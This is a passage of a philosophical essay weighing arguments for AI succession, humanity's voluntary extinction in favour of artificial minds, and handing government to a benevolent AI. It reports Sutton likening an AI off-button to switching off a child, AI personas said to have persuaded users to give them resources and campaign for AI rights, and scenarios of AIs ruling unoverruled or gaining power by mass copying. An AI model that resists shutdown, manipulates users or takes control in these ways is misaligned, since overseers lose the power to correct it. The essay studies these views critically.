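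Sutton also calls the current situation "pretty bad", thinks humanity's record is far from perfect, and warns against humans feeling entitled because they were here first. Patel replied that a Russian in the 1900s could have thought the tsar was governing badly and still have wanted to know what kind of change was on offer before supporting a revolution. Sutton answered that change should be voluntary rather than imposed. This is hard to reconcile with his claims that succession is inevitable, which would mean nobody can refuse it, and that no organisation speaks for humanity, which would mean nobody can accept it on humanity's behalf. Perhaps Sutton means that each person should choose whether to accept augmentation, but those who declined would then live in a world that others had chosen.

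### Better lives for someone else

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, makes a more careful argument, and one that doesn't depend on succession being likely. The paper appeared in the journal *Bioethics* and concludes that humanity should arrange its own extinction. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including the capacity for consciousness, love and joy.
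2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out ageing, cruelty and other human failings, so these minds could have much better lives than ours.
3. When people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should, even if this changes who will exist.
4. The land, energy and materials that support humans would do more good if they supported artificial creatures.
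5. Once such creatures are possible, people should therefore let humanity die out and leave them the resources.

Shiller rules out force and suicide as ways to replace humanity. Each generation could instead be smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. Anyone who wanted human children could have them. Shiller argues that replacement would be "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species", but doesn't insist that it is a duty.

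Shiller's defence of the principle about future generations starts from climate change. Policies on fuel affect who meets whom and when they have children, so most of the people who live in a hotter world would never have been born in a cooler one. As long as their lives are worth living, they can't complain that the policy made them worse off. Most of us still think it would be wrong to wreck the climate for our own profit. Shiller argues that the wrong must lie in choosing a future with less well-being over one with more, since the policy doesn't harm particular people. It is then hard to explain why people should avoid making the future worse but have no reason to make it better.

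In medical ethics, the philosopher Julian Savulescu similarly holds that parents who can choose between possible children should pick the one likely to have the best life. Shiller includes artificial children in that choice and argues that they would likely have better lives than human children, so the principle favors creating them instead.

AI succession can appeal to people who want to maximize well-being. Suppose a valley can support either a thousand people whose lives score 60 out of 100 or ten thousand AIs whose lives score 90. The AIs would have both higher total well-being (900,000 to 60,000) and higher average well-being (90 to 60). But the argument also depends on whether a good life that never begins is a loss to anybody. Someone might believe that we owe decent lives to any future people who will exist, without believing that we owe it to the best possible creatures to create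 them. For that person, the AIs' higher scores would be no reason to replace the people.

Shiller answers several objections. If overcoming our imperfections makes life meaningful, designers could give artificial creatures the ideal number of imperfections, including bad luck in love. If doctors could perfect humans instead, the perfected humans would still need farmland. If humans add to the world's diversity, a few small communities of them would be enough. The last answer shows that Shiller mainly wants most of the resources to go to artificial creatures, and that the argument has little to do with extinction as such.

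The argument also relies on substrate neutrality, the claim that whether a being is made of silicon or flesh makes no moral difference in itself. But a person can accept substrate neutrality and reject the conclusion, as Ngo does. Substrate neutrality implies that an artificial mind's pain counts as much as a similar human pain, but not that humans are interchangeable with whoever would do better in their place.

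The phrase "at a comparatively low cost to ourselves" is the most problematic part of Shiller's argument. Shiller considers the loss from extinction small because the last generations could live comfortably. But someone who cares whether there will be people in a thousand years would still lose something enormous, however comfortable their own life. Shiller regards this attachment as a bias like favouring one's own race or sex, so the argument depends heavily on whether partiality towards one's own species is that kind of bias. Crawford would also reject measuring everyone's lives on a single scale. Shiller accepts that sceptics may treat the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions, and suggests that they could deny that we can ever know whether an artificial mind is conscious. But this would only postpone the moral question until there is a better theory of consciousness.

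Daniel Faggella, an AI entrepreneur and market researcher, makes a related argument in his campaign for a "worthy successor". The Center for Genetics and Society carries part of a June 2025 WIRED report on a symposium he held. Faggella defines a worthy successor as an intelligence so powerful and wise that "you would gladly prefer that it (not humanity)" decide the future of life. Unlike Shiller, who is concerned with who will have the best lives, Faggella is concerned with who should decide, a role humans could lose without dying out.

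Faggella compares consciousness, and the moral value that comes with it, to a flame that humanity now carries and that may be the rarest thing in the universe. Faggella suggests that if AI could carry the flame much further and experience kinds of bliss that humans can't imagine, we should let it. Even if the AI is conscious, this argument only works for someone who cares more about the flame than about the people carrying it. Defining a worthy successor as an AI whose rule one would "gladly prefer" has a similar problem, because anyone with that preference has already accepted succession. Crawford and Faggella could agree about everything an AI could do and still disagree about whether it was worthy.

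### Children of human culture

The fourth argument, reflected in the title of Moravec's *Mind Children*, is that AIs are our children in the sense that matters, because they come from human work and culture. Parents expect their children to outlive them, surpass them and reject some of their opinions. On this view, we should be glad to leave AIs the world, whether or not they have our genes.

The economist Robin Hanson adds that values change so much over the centuries that our biological descendants may become as strange to us as AIs would be. A medieval monk would dislike much about a modern city, but few people think he should have been able to veto it. On this view, people who dread AI because its values will differ from ours really dread the future in general.

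Sutton also compares AIs to children. According to Landymore, he asked the *Wall Street Journal* whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports a debate in which Sutton suggested treating some AIs, though not self-driving cars, as citizens rather than tools, and called it unethical to treat powerful AIs as slaves.

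The argument depends on AIs inheriting good values. A language model learns about people's values from an enormous amount of human writing, but it may not share them, just as a con man may understand his victim's hopes and fears without caring about them. Patel adds that even real kinship isn't enough. The Nazis were human, but people wouldn't happily hand the future to Nazis merely because they were our descendants. He concludes that people should try to give AIs good values, as they do with children. Sutton asked in reply whether there are any values everyone could agree on, but parents raise honest children without settling that question.

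Sutton told Patel that we can choose whether to see AIs as offspring and celebrate them or see them as strangers and be horrified. If this is a choice, comparing AIs to offspring can reassure people who already see them that way, but it gives everyone else no reason to agree.

Even if AIs are our children, it doesn't follow that we should disappear, since parents usually keep their homes and their votes after their children grow up. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, the philosopher John Danaher makes the more modest argument that creating such beings could make our own lives more meaningful, partly because they would help to ensure that human-like lives continue after we die. Someone could agree and still want the artificial children to grow up alongside human ones. But Danaher's point would still support Shiller's argument, because people would lose less by dying out if their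 heirs carried on with things they cared about.

### Scott Alexander's conditions

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay starts from the quarrel between Page and Musk. Alexander first thought their values were irreconcilable, but then realised he could take either side, depending on what he imagined the AIs would be like. In his optimistic story, humans and AIs live together peacefully, some merge, and the machines and cyborgs eventually settle the galaxy. Humans stay on Earth or die out, perhaps because they prefer sexbots to relationships. The successors remember humans fondly and have art, political squabbles and monuments to great robots of the past. In the pessimistic story, an unconscious machine kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paper clips.

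Alexander puts consciousness first among the things that make the difference, because its disappearance from the universe might be a total loss. With luck, anything clever enough to outcompete us will be conscious. But consciousness might require a particular way of processing information that AIs don't use, in which case the galaxy could fill up with brilliant machines that experience nothing.

He would also be more willing to accept successors who were clearly separate individuals. Millions of copies of a language model already run at once, but many copies working together might resemble a hive mind more than a nation.

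Alexander hopes the successors would also have art, science, philosophy and curiosity. Some of these would come with almost any goal, since even a machine whose only goal was to make paper clips would study physics to make them more efficiently. Music is less certain, because it may be a by-product of how human brains developed, and a ruthless designer might remove it.

Alexander doesn't expect humans to merge with AI by default, though some people hope to avoid the question of succession that way. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, a human and a program together could beat a program alone, but now the human adds nothing. Alexander expects the human brain to stop adding anything to partnerships with AI too, and a real merger would require so much rewiring that the result might no longer be the same person's brain.

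Even an AI that met every condition would leave Alexander uneasy. He imagines an advanced alien fleet on its way to kill everyone and take Earth's resources. The aliens have hopes and dreams and are superior to us by most measures, but he bets that even Page would want humanity to win. His explanation is that the aliens would be violating rights to life, liberty and property. He says he would be most willing to accept replacement by AIs that didn't want to replace us by force.

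Part of the dispute about succession is therefore about what AIs will be like. If Page expected the first story and Musk the second, they could have shared every value and still disagreed. But different expectations can't explain the whole dispute. A galaxy of contented robots whose human makers had gradually died out would satisfy Alexander's conditions fairly well, yet Crawford would still have every reason to call it a catastrophe, and humanism explains that difference. Alexander also warns successionists that the kind of AI he could accept won't appear by default and that people must work to create it.

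### The New York symposium

Faggella held another invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025, and Sigal Samuel attended for Vox. The organisers let Samuel name only the keynote speakers. The audience included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that help shape the American government's AI policy. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told them that AI should be a tool for human flourishing. Faggella said it took courage to enter "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you".

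Faggella's own talk, which included the argument about the flame, received loud applause. Faggella argued that it would be silly to preserve the species exactly as it is and tie "all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes". A couple of dozen people then moved to a hotel balcony, where they disagreed about what they wanted, and not everyone accepted the name "successionist". Some were transhumanists, who want technology to improve people and keep some version of humanity going. Others were posthumanists, who want humanity to give rise to descendants that leave it behind.

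A biologist sitting with Samuel wanted humans to merge with AI. He would ask AI how best to do it, then "take it off the leash" to direct its own evolution and ours. He said only a select group of people would make it through. Another man with them, a researcher at a major AI company, thought it would be fine if no humans survived, because AIs have learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on in them. "So on the cosmic level," he said, "I'm okay with it." This version of the argument from descent is weak, because a library that outlived us would also preserve our writing, and few people would call it our heir.

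Samuel concludes that successionism is no longer a fringe view and is becoming highly influential. There is better evidence that the view is influential than that it is widely held. Faggella chose the guests, and Carson and Samuel both attended without agreeing, so we can't infer from the presence of employees from three AI companies what most of their colleagues believe. Jaron Lanier, a virtual-reality pioneer and critic of Silicon Valley, told the *Wall Street Journal* that few people think humans should get out of the way, but that those who do hold positions of great influence, and both claims are plausible.

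### People who want to become the successors

The biologist on the balcony wouldn't fit the usual definition of a successionist, because he wanted to join the machines. Torres complained in October 2026 that the label hides people like him, who want transformed humans rather than separate AIs to take over. Torres expects more public quarrels between this group and the successionists, since they agree only that something should replace humanity, and disagree about what.

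Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has argued that people will have to merge with machines to survive superintelligence, and has signed up with a company that hopes to preserve brains so they can be digitised later. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that digital human minds might one day help humanity "transcend its physical limitations", while warning of risks. Torres doesn't think either of them is an AI successionist.

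Torres separates a "replacement view", that posthumans should take the place of ordinary humans, from a "coexistence view", that both could live side by side. Torres considers coexistence wildly implausible because ordinary humans would be useless in a posthuman economy and would use up land and energy that the posthumans wanted, so they would soon die out. Kulveit and colleagues raise a similar, serious worry about an economy run by AI.

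But Torres sometimes treats this prediction as evidence of what people want. Amodei's remarks about longer lives and digital minds don't amount to a wish for everyone else to die, and Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say such a thing publicly. If coexistence is impossible, people who hope for it are badly mistaken about the future, but their values still differ from those of the researcher who was cheerful about there being no humans at all.

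Torres is right that the word "successionist" leaves these people out, and they are also hard to fit into the humanist explanation. A person who wants to be uploaded may give reasons Crawford would recognise, such as escaping disease, living longer and having more choice about how to spend that time. A humanist would ask whether an upload is still one of us, and what would happen to people who preferred to keep their bodies.

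## Arguments for keeping the future human, and the replies

A humanist can easily reject an AI successor that feels nothing or kills everyone, but it is harder to reject one without these faults. Suppose the AIs are conscious, kind and curious, love music, satisfy all of Scott Alexander's conditions and would have better lives than people do. A humanist who still refuses them might appeal to loyalty to one's own species, the worth of keeping what already exists, or people's right to decide. They might also ask how anyone could be sure that the AIs were this good, since a mistake would be permanent.

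### Loyalty to one's own species

In the essay *Why I Am Not a Successionist*, the AI researcher Nina Panickssery opposes succession because she prefers her own kind, much as people prefer their relatives. She would not sterilise or kill her family so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place, and she does not expect everyone else to prefer her family to their own. She concedes that a definition of moral value that required human bodies would be hard to justify. If extinction were nearly certain anyway, she would think it worth trying to build a worthy successor.

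Critics call this speciesism. The philosopher Bernard Williams answered the charge in an essay called "The Human Prejudice", which Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, explains and defends. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The universe has no point of view, so nothing matters from the universe's point of view.
2. Humans matter to humans, and "it's a human being" works as a reason for us without further support.
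3. Critics would rather base moral status on properties such as sentience, rationality or moral agency.
4. If those properties matter because we care about them, they are on the same footing as being human, which we also care about. If they are "simply better", the critic has to explain what that means without a cosmic scale of importance.
5. The critic therefore has no firmer ground than someone who favours humans.

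This is a good answer to Larry Page's talk of cosmic evolution, but it is less decisive against more careful opponents. Julian Savulescu replies that pain is bad, and that its badness gives us a reason to relieve it whatever we care about. Grau answers that if we can have reasons that don't depend on what we care about, humans could have one to care about humanity. That seems right, but it doesn't settle the dispute in either side's favor.

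A racist could also copy Williams's argument and claim that "he's one of us" needs no further support. Williams pointed out that racists usually add false claims about intelligence or character. Savulescu replies that this is only how racists have happened to behave, and Williams himself admitted that favouring humans could still be a prejudice despite this difference.

Williams also imagined aliens wiser and better than us who concluded that the universe would be better off without us. He suspected that people who deny that species matters would have to collaborate with them. The philosopher Peter Singer more or less agrees. He thinks that if a fair-minded and far-sighted judge found no other way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, we should ignore our tribal instincts and say "I'm on the side that does what is right". Most people would probably resist the aliens, but the depth of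 their loyalty to humanity doesn't show that it is justified.

The best reply to Williams is that loyalty to other humans can be justified but has limited weight. Williams observed that when we hear there are human beings in a burning building, we rush to save them without needing to know anything else. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) vary this example in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*. If the humans are permanently unconscious, saving them is much less urgent. If one room holds a permanently unconscious human and another holds a benevolent extraterrestrial with a mind like ours, they think we must save the extraterrestrial. They think we might favour the human only if both are persons. They tentatively base this preference on humans' shared history of developing the abilities that make them persons, and they think it matters only once we have done what we owe to every person.

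These cases are convincing about rescue, but the argument for succession needs more. The extraterrestrial already exists and will die if we leave, whereas Derek Shiller's artificial creatures don't exist yet, so there is nobody to rescue. Even a weak preference for humans may be enough to decide against creating replacements, because nobody yet has a claim that it would override. That preference would count for much less once conscious AIs existed and needed electricity to stay alive. Partiality is therefore a better reason not to build successors than to treat them badly once they exist.

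Robin Hanson accepts loyalty to one's own kind but argues that AIs belong to it. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he writes that for at least ten thousand years culture has shaped human behaviour more than DNA has. He argues that AIs will be literally our descendants because they will pick up our laughter, friendship, law and liberty. Natural selection, he adds, favours creatures that side with their descendants. He compares people who fear AI to someone who forbids space travel because the settlers would eventually outnumber everyone on Earth.

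But natural selection is a poor guide to what we should want, since following it would also mean giving up contraception. Most people would also feel differently about the settlers because they would be somebody's grandchildren. Carlsmith adds in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* that Hanson is too quick to conclude that AIs trained for human jobs will have values like ours.

### Keeping what already exists

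The philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) gives a reason that even an outsider could share. In *Rescuing conservatism*, he defends "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something more valuable could replace it. We can value a thing as the particular thing it is, or because of its special relation to us. Pugh and colleagues illustrate this with the Great Pyramid. If builders could put up a finer pyramid only by demolishing the old one, many of us would tell them to leave it alone. A family might also keep a wobbly dining table because a much-loved relative made it.

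Cohen thought humans were worth preserving both because they are valuable creatures and because "they are us". He didn't even want to remove all our bad traits, since those traits are part of what we are.

Someone who wants to maximise value can reply that Cohen left out a source of value. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) points out that historical significance can be such a source. The old pyramid may then be worth more than the new one, and we don't need a special bias to explain keeping it. But humanity's history would then be weighed against the AIs' happiness, and enough happy AIs would outweigh it. Cohen accepted that a large enough gain could justify replacement, though he thought we should still mourn what we had lost.

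In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) prefers a version called object-affecting conservatism. Roughly, demolition is a loss to the old pyramid, but it is not a loss to anything if the new one never exists. Many people doubt Shiller's argument for a similar reason, because they think a good life that never begins is a loss to nobody.

Under Shiller's plan, however, nobody is killed. Every living person gets a comfortable old age, and each generation is smaller than the last. To object, a conservative has to want to preserve humanity as a continuing whole, not just the humans alive today.

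*Why worry about future generations?* (Scheffler, 2018) gives four reasons why people might want humanity to continue. We love humanity. Much of what we do, such as looking for a cure for cancer, loses its point if nobody comes after us. We value singing, jokes and family celebrations, which would disappear with us. There is also a kind of reciprocity, because future people need us in order to exist and we need them for some of the value of our own lives. Scheffler thinks most of us would find the universal infertility in P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* unbearably depressing, even though nobody in it has to die early.

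In her review of the book, the philosopher Hilary Greaves objects that Scheffler mostly describes what we already care about. Someone who wonders why humanity should continue will also wonder why they should love humanity.

Crocker (2021), in *Is It Future Generations That Are Important?*, makes a more damaging objection by changing the end of James's story. When the youngest humans are in their seventies, aliens crash-land on Earth and eagerly learn everything they can about human culture. Soon they are debating whether Hamlet was truly mad, and one is helping a man named Bob add to his collection of beer bottle caps. The last humans would still be sorry to die out, but much less so. Crocker also imagines aliens kidnapping the residents of Calgary and raising their descendants without any knowledge of Earth. We might love those descendants and wish them well, but Scheffler's other reasons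 for caring about them would be gone. Most of what Scheffler describes is attachment to a culture, which conscious AIs could inherit.

People might also come to love AIs as they love their grandchildren, but being able to form such an attachment is no reason to form it. Parents would have loved a different baby just as much, yet they don't want to exchange their own.

It also matters how an attachment changes. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit warns that some ChatGPT 4o personas have already persuaded people to give them resources, depend on them emotionally and campaign for AI rights, though the personas had not necessarily made much progress in moral philosophy. A conservative would have little left to object to if people's loyalties shifted after long and free reflection, but a shift caused by a product designed to keep them talking would deserve much less respect.

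### Who may decide

Kulveit also argues that succession would be illegitimate. Most people want their children to inherit the future, so successionists could get their way mainly by force or trickery. He cites no survey to support this, but it is plausible. Chin and colleagues worry that an ideology might instead persuade humanity to stop setting its own goals. They mention Way of the Future, a 2015 attempt to found a religion worshipping an AI godhead. Its converts had no right to hand over anyone's life but their own.

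Successionists can reply that no generation consents to its successors. In a 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, Hanson observed that as change speeds up and lifespans don't shorten, more people will live to see younger people who have more power and hold values they dislike. Successionists can add that the ancient Greeks never agreed to be succeeded by us, and that we are glad they didn't prevent it.

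Carlsmith thinks the Greeks are a poor example. Nearly any creature is glad that nobody arranged for creatures with different values to exist in its place. If we carelessly created beings who wanted to maximise suffering, they would be glad too. A better question is whether the Greeks would approve of us after hearing our reasons. If we could convince Aristotle that slavery was wrong, he would have been mistaken by his own standards to prevent its abolition. But Hanson thinks values change mostly through competition and accident. In that case, the Greeks might have been horrified by us even after a full explanation. We might be horrified by our own heirs in the same way, and that would give us no reason to welcome them.

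Carlsmith is still uneasy about controlling what future people value, and he has some reason to be. Anyone who wants to prevent AI successors because their values will differ from ours has to explain why it is acceptable for our human descendants' values to differ just as much.

A humanist can reply that a company that built AIs to run the world would be taking something from people who were still alive, and we normally think that requires their consent. A couple, by contrast, don't need their neighbours' permission to have a child, because the neighbours keep their homes and votes and can have children too. This is a strong objection to a handover that most people oppose, but it doesn't apply to Shiller's plan if everyone freely decides to have fewer children until there are none.

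Kulveit also argues that, even then, people alive today would have no right to choose extinction on behalf of all potential future humans, or to betray the ancestors who struggled to get us here. The appeal to ancestors has some force. But if potential humans have a claim on us, it is hard to see why potential AIs don't, and there could be far more of them. Legitimacy gives us a reason to ask people whether they accept AI succession, and to respect their answer even if it is yes.

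### The risk of a permanent mistake

The arguments so far assume that the AIs are conscious. If humanity stepped aside for machines that felt nothing, nobody would be left to regret it. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) treats digital minds as mostly a matter for the future. Today's AI systems don't appear to be moral patients under the usual theories of morality and cognition. For them to count, most of those theories would have to be wrong, or the systems would have to satisfy them in some way that isn't obvious. Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, isn't convinced that the laws of nature allow our kind of consciousness in anything digital or non-biological. Kulveit adds that what we value about people may be too subtle to put into words, so a designer could leave it out without noticing.

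A successionist can accept all of this and reply that it is a reason to wait, not to refuse. Simple arithmetic supports the reply, at least for people who think we can add up value. Let H be the value of a human future, A the larger value of a future of conscious AIs, and p the probability that the AIs are conscious. Suppose unconscious AIs are worth nothing, and that by paying a cost c we could wait and find out for certain. The options are then worth:

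- Replace humanity now: p × A
- Never replace humanity: H
- Find out first, then choose: p × A + (1 − p) × H − c

If p is 0.9 and A is ten times H, replacing humanity now is worth 9H and never replacing it is worth H. Finding out first whether AIs would be conscious is worth 9.1H minus the value lost by waiting, so it is the best option if that loss is below 0.1H. Never replacing humanity is by far the worst option, so doubt about consciousness can't justify it to someone who thinks conscious AIs would be worth that much. Crawford can reject the calculation because he denies that value can be measured on such a scale, but then he is relying on his view of value, not on uncertainty about consciousness.

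The wait could be very long, though, because nobody knows what evidence would show whether an AI has feelings. An AI trained on human writing might describe its feelings beautifully whether or not it had any. If nobody ever finds out, "wait until we know" amounts to a refusal. Kulveit suggests that people use the time to become much wiser, both individually and collectively. A wiser humanity might then choose some kind of handover after thinking it over, which he considers very different from letting competition decide. Waiting too long is also easier to reverse than extinction, since people could still change their minds.

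### Apes, llamas and uploads

Humans are themselves the successors of an earlier species. Panickssery does not object to our having evolved from chimpanzees, or more exactly from apes that were the ancestors of both chimpanzees and humans. She would also accept an equally gradual improvement of humans, provided each generation came from the one before and approved of the next. She contrasts this with a case in which chimpanzees are replaced, however admirable their replacements. The chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet.

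Some people have asked Panickssery why the process she finds acceptable couldn't run faster. Suppose a computer held faithful copies of her and her family and rapidly simulated a vast number of generations, and their distant descendants then came out and repopulated the Earth. She says this might be fine, but only if the simulation had no bugs, the copies lived lives as real as ours, and every generation in between lived in full. She includes the last condition because she values her children for themselves, not as a way of getting grandchildren. She also considers editing her own genes one by one until she had turned into her own remote descendant. She is unsure about that, but leans towards yes if she could reflect on each step and endorse it.

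Her conditions are descent and approval, and neither speed nor silicon seems to bother her. Approval is weaker protection than it looks. No ape approved of becoming human, so our own evolution fails the test. Successive approvals also put no limit on the eventual outcome, because each generation might be delighted with its children even though the first would have been appalled by the hundredth.

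Descent is more promising, but Hanson would say that AIs already descend from us through culture. Panickssery could answer that a llama that learned its behavior from chimpanzees is still a llama. To accept uploads as well, she needs a kind of descent that doesn't depend on biology, such as continuity with particular people. An upload of her brother might have that continuity, but a language model trained on the writing of millions of strangers does not.

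Someone who cares about agency would also ask who controls the process. Nobody controlled the apes' evolution, but uploaded people would live on a computer that somebody owned, and the owner could change their surroundings, edit their memories or switch them off. If uploads controlled their own hardware, and people who preferred to keep their bodies also kept their land and votes, a humanist of this kind would have little reason to object. If a company controlled the hardware, the uploads would be even more dependent than the family in the house by the lake.

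### Who counts as humanity

Whether uploads replace humanity depends partly on whether they are part of it. Sauchelli complains that writers on existential risk seldom specify who "we" are. The philosopher Toby Ord would count new kinds of moral agents we create as part of humanity. On that definition, humanity might survive even if AI persons outlived every biological human.

Sauchelli compares animalism, which holds that each of us is a living organism, with the psychological approach, which holds that each of us is a mind, continuing through such things as memory, character and consciousness. Many people think that if surgeons moved your brain into another body, you would wake up in the new body. This intuition favours the psychological approach. Both accounts have several versions, which differ on who could be one of us.

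| What we are | A species descended from ours | An uploaded person | A conscious AI on silicon chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of *Homo sapiens* | No | No | No |
| Organisms of our species or a suitably related one | Yes | No | No |
| Minds that need living tissue | Yes, if their minds are like ours | No | No |
| Minds that could run on other materials | Yes, if their minds are like ours | Yes | Possibly |

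Ordinary usage of "human" may be more flexible than any of these. Savulescu imagines discovering that half the human population is made of silicon. He thinks we wouldn't much mind, and concludes that species doesn't matter. Grau replies that we would go on calling these people human, because the everyday idea of a human being never depended on chemistry or genes. That seems right, partly because we would already have worked with them, argued with them and married them. AIs might come to count as human in the same way after living among people for a long time, but successors that arrived only as the last people were disappearing would not have that chance.

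Defining humanity broadly enough to include AIs still leaves objections to succession. If AIs killed all biological humans, humanity in this broad sense would survive, but the killing would still be a massacre. If biological humans died out peacefully, people who wanted grandchildren would still not have them.

### Equals or heirs

The legitimacy argument is the easiest for an agency-based humanist to use, because people who can't refuse to be replaced are not shaping their own future. The argument from permanent mistakes also fits, since keeping options open lets people go on choosing. The conservation argument fits less well, because Crawford praises people for overturning ways of life that had lasted thousands of years. He can hardly favour existing things in general, though he can want to conserve people's power to choose.

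Partiality fits Crawford's view that each agent has its own values. But the value of agency alone doesn't support partiality. If it is good for people to choose their aims and shape their future, it is hard to see why it wouldn't also be good for an AI that could do the same. Deutsch would call such an AI a person. Crawford can deny that the AI matters for its own sake only by relying on his anthropocentrism, which would also make it hard to explain why we should save the extraterrestrial from the fire.

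A humanism based on agency may therefore have to accept AI persons as equals, but that is very different from being replaced by them. A country can make immigrants full citizens without replacing its existing citizens. *Eigenism* (2026) similarly rejects "the temptation of replacement", the utilitarian thought that we should give way to digital minds that are cheaper to run and easier to keep happy. It holds that new minds come to matter to us by joining our society, not by multiplying. This is sensible advice about how quickly to admit them, but it is less convincing as an account of who matters, because a mind in pain deserves help even if it has never joined a society.

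Equal rights for AIs could lead to a handover, because AIs could multiply very fast. A baby takes about 18 years to become a voter, while someone might copy an AI a million times overnight. If every copy had a vote, whoever made the most copies could win every election. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues more generally that rights for digital people could prevent massive injustices, but that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving them more legitimate power. It suggests that sentient digital minds should at least be able to express their interests freely and accurately, refuse tasks for good reasons, and say so if they want to leave their situation. People could grant all of this without giving up control of their future.

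Voting is a harder case. A humanist could deny votes to copies on the grounds that nobody should be able to manufacture voters. Since this rule would be about copying rather than species, it would apply equally to a billionaire who uploaded himself ten thousand times. But it would give no reason to exclude an AI person who couldn't be copied, had lived in a town for thirty years and wanted to stand for the council. A humanist who cared only about agency would have to allow the AI's candidacy.

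## Handing control to a benevolent AI

A handover to an AI that ruled kindly and well is the hardest case for a humanist. Unlike an elected AI, this AI would face no scheduled vote that could remove it. People might live longer, safer and happier lives than any human government could give them, and lack only the power to decide where civilisation goes. A humanist would then have to decide whether those lives or that power matters more, a choice that doesn't arise if an AI kills everyone, because people lose both.

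A humanist who values both agency and well-being has to say how much of one they would give up for the other. About 60 million people die each year. If an AI government could prevent a tenth of those deaths and a human one couldn't, keeping a human government would mean about six million more deaths a year, which is a great loss to accept for the sake of self-government. But an AI could also supply cures to a human government, as drug companies do now, without running the country. Supporters of a handover therefore have to show that AI would do much more good by governing than by helping the people who govern.

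### Scott Alexander's versions of AI rule

In his October 2026 essay "Against Against Handover", Scott Alexander separates two views that critics often conflate, as Parekh explains in *AI* (2026). Successionists think AI should rule the Earth even at the expense of human interests. Handoverists think humans should keep putting their own interests first, but might serve those interests best by handing control to aligned AIs, which reliably have the aims people intended. Alexander finds handoverism plausible. It can even be a humanist view by Pinker's definition, since its purpose is human flourishing.

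Alexander describes five versions of AI rule: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. Parekh places them on a slider that starts with today's human control. The names suggest how much the versions could differ. Kemalism was the founding ideology of the Turkish republic, whose army saw itself as the guardian of the constitution and several times removed elected governments and later returned power to civilians. An AI with a similar role would leave politics to people most of the time. A president holds an office that others have defined, and the members of a parliament can disagree with one another. In political philosophy, a night-watchman state only protects people from violence, theft and fraud.

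For someone who values agency, how much work an AI does matters less than whether people can overrule it. An AI president that ran every ministry but faced an election every four years would leave people in control. If an AI night watchman did almost nothing but could not be dismissed, people would be free only as long as it left them alone.

In the most extreme version, nobody overrules the AI. Teslo quotes Alexander as saying that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". Alexander suggests giving it a single instruction, "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo and Parekh both think he prefers this version.

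Someone could also defend a handover by treating government as a service that AI could automate like any other. The argument would go roughly like this:

1. People want a government for what it does for them, such as keeping the streets safe, running the courts and mending the roads.
2. They already leave nearly all this work to officials they have never met.
3. A sufficiently capable and aligned AI would do the work better than the officials.
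4. People should therefore let it.

Few people would insist that humans repair the roads, but governments also decide where the roads go. If a new road would cut twenty minutes from everyone's journey to work but require demolishing a village, engineering skill can't settle whether to build it. An AI might understand both the commuters and the villagers better than any minister, and weigh their interests more fairly. That would satisfy someone who only wanted a good decision, but the villagers might also want to argue their case to people who could be persuaded, and to vote against those people if they weren't.

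In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reports that supporters often compare a handover to self-driving cars. Once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less. The comparison works for many jobs inside government but not for government as a whole, because everyone agrees that fewer crashes are better, whereas people disagree about what a good society looks like. The passenger in a self-driving car also still chooses the destination.

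Few supporters describe in detail how a handover would work. Teslo finds the most concrete account in AI 2040, a proposal by some of the best-known people in AI safety.

### AIs that change their minds about morality

Alexander's handover is meant to serve human interests, whereas Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, defends one meant to serve everyone who might ever exist. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of a blogger who wrote this personal guest post as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI.

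The post gives three reasons for letting AIs make most high-stakes decisions. AIs could be more virtuous than people, because designers can build them with moral aims, while no such aims guided human evolution. They could also be much cleverer, which would help with problems such as dividing the resources of space without wasting them in a race. And they could be faster, which would help because new technology might create dangers more quickly than governments can respond. Bentham's Bulldog doesn't think Claude is coherent enough to be president, but would generally prefer its decisions to those of most presidents. AI models do often give sensible answers to hard questions, but behaving well in conversation is weak evidence of how anyone would use absolute power.

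Bentham's Bulldog wants these AIs to be philosophically reflective, because a small moral error could waste nearly everything. Such AIs would consider moral arguments and sometimes change their values in response. For example, philosophers disagree about which populations are best. Totalism adds up everyone's well-being, while a critical-level theory counts an extra life as good only if its well-being is above some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10 and a civilisation creates a trillion minds, each with a well-being of 5. A totalist scores this at plus 5 trillion. A critical-level theorist subtracts 10 from each mind's score and gets minus 5 trillion.

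The post then compares three futures. In an optimal world, AIs arrange everything according to the correct values, if there are any. In a compromise world, they follow a bargain between reasonable moral theories, perhaps by giving each theory seats in an imaginary parliament in proportion to how many people would hold it after careful reflection. In an unguided world, people muddle through much as they do now. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a compromise world has less than a tenth of the value of an optimal one, and that an unguided world has less than a tenth of the value of a compromise world.

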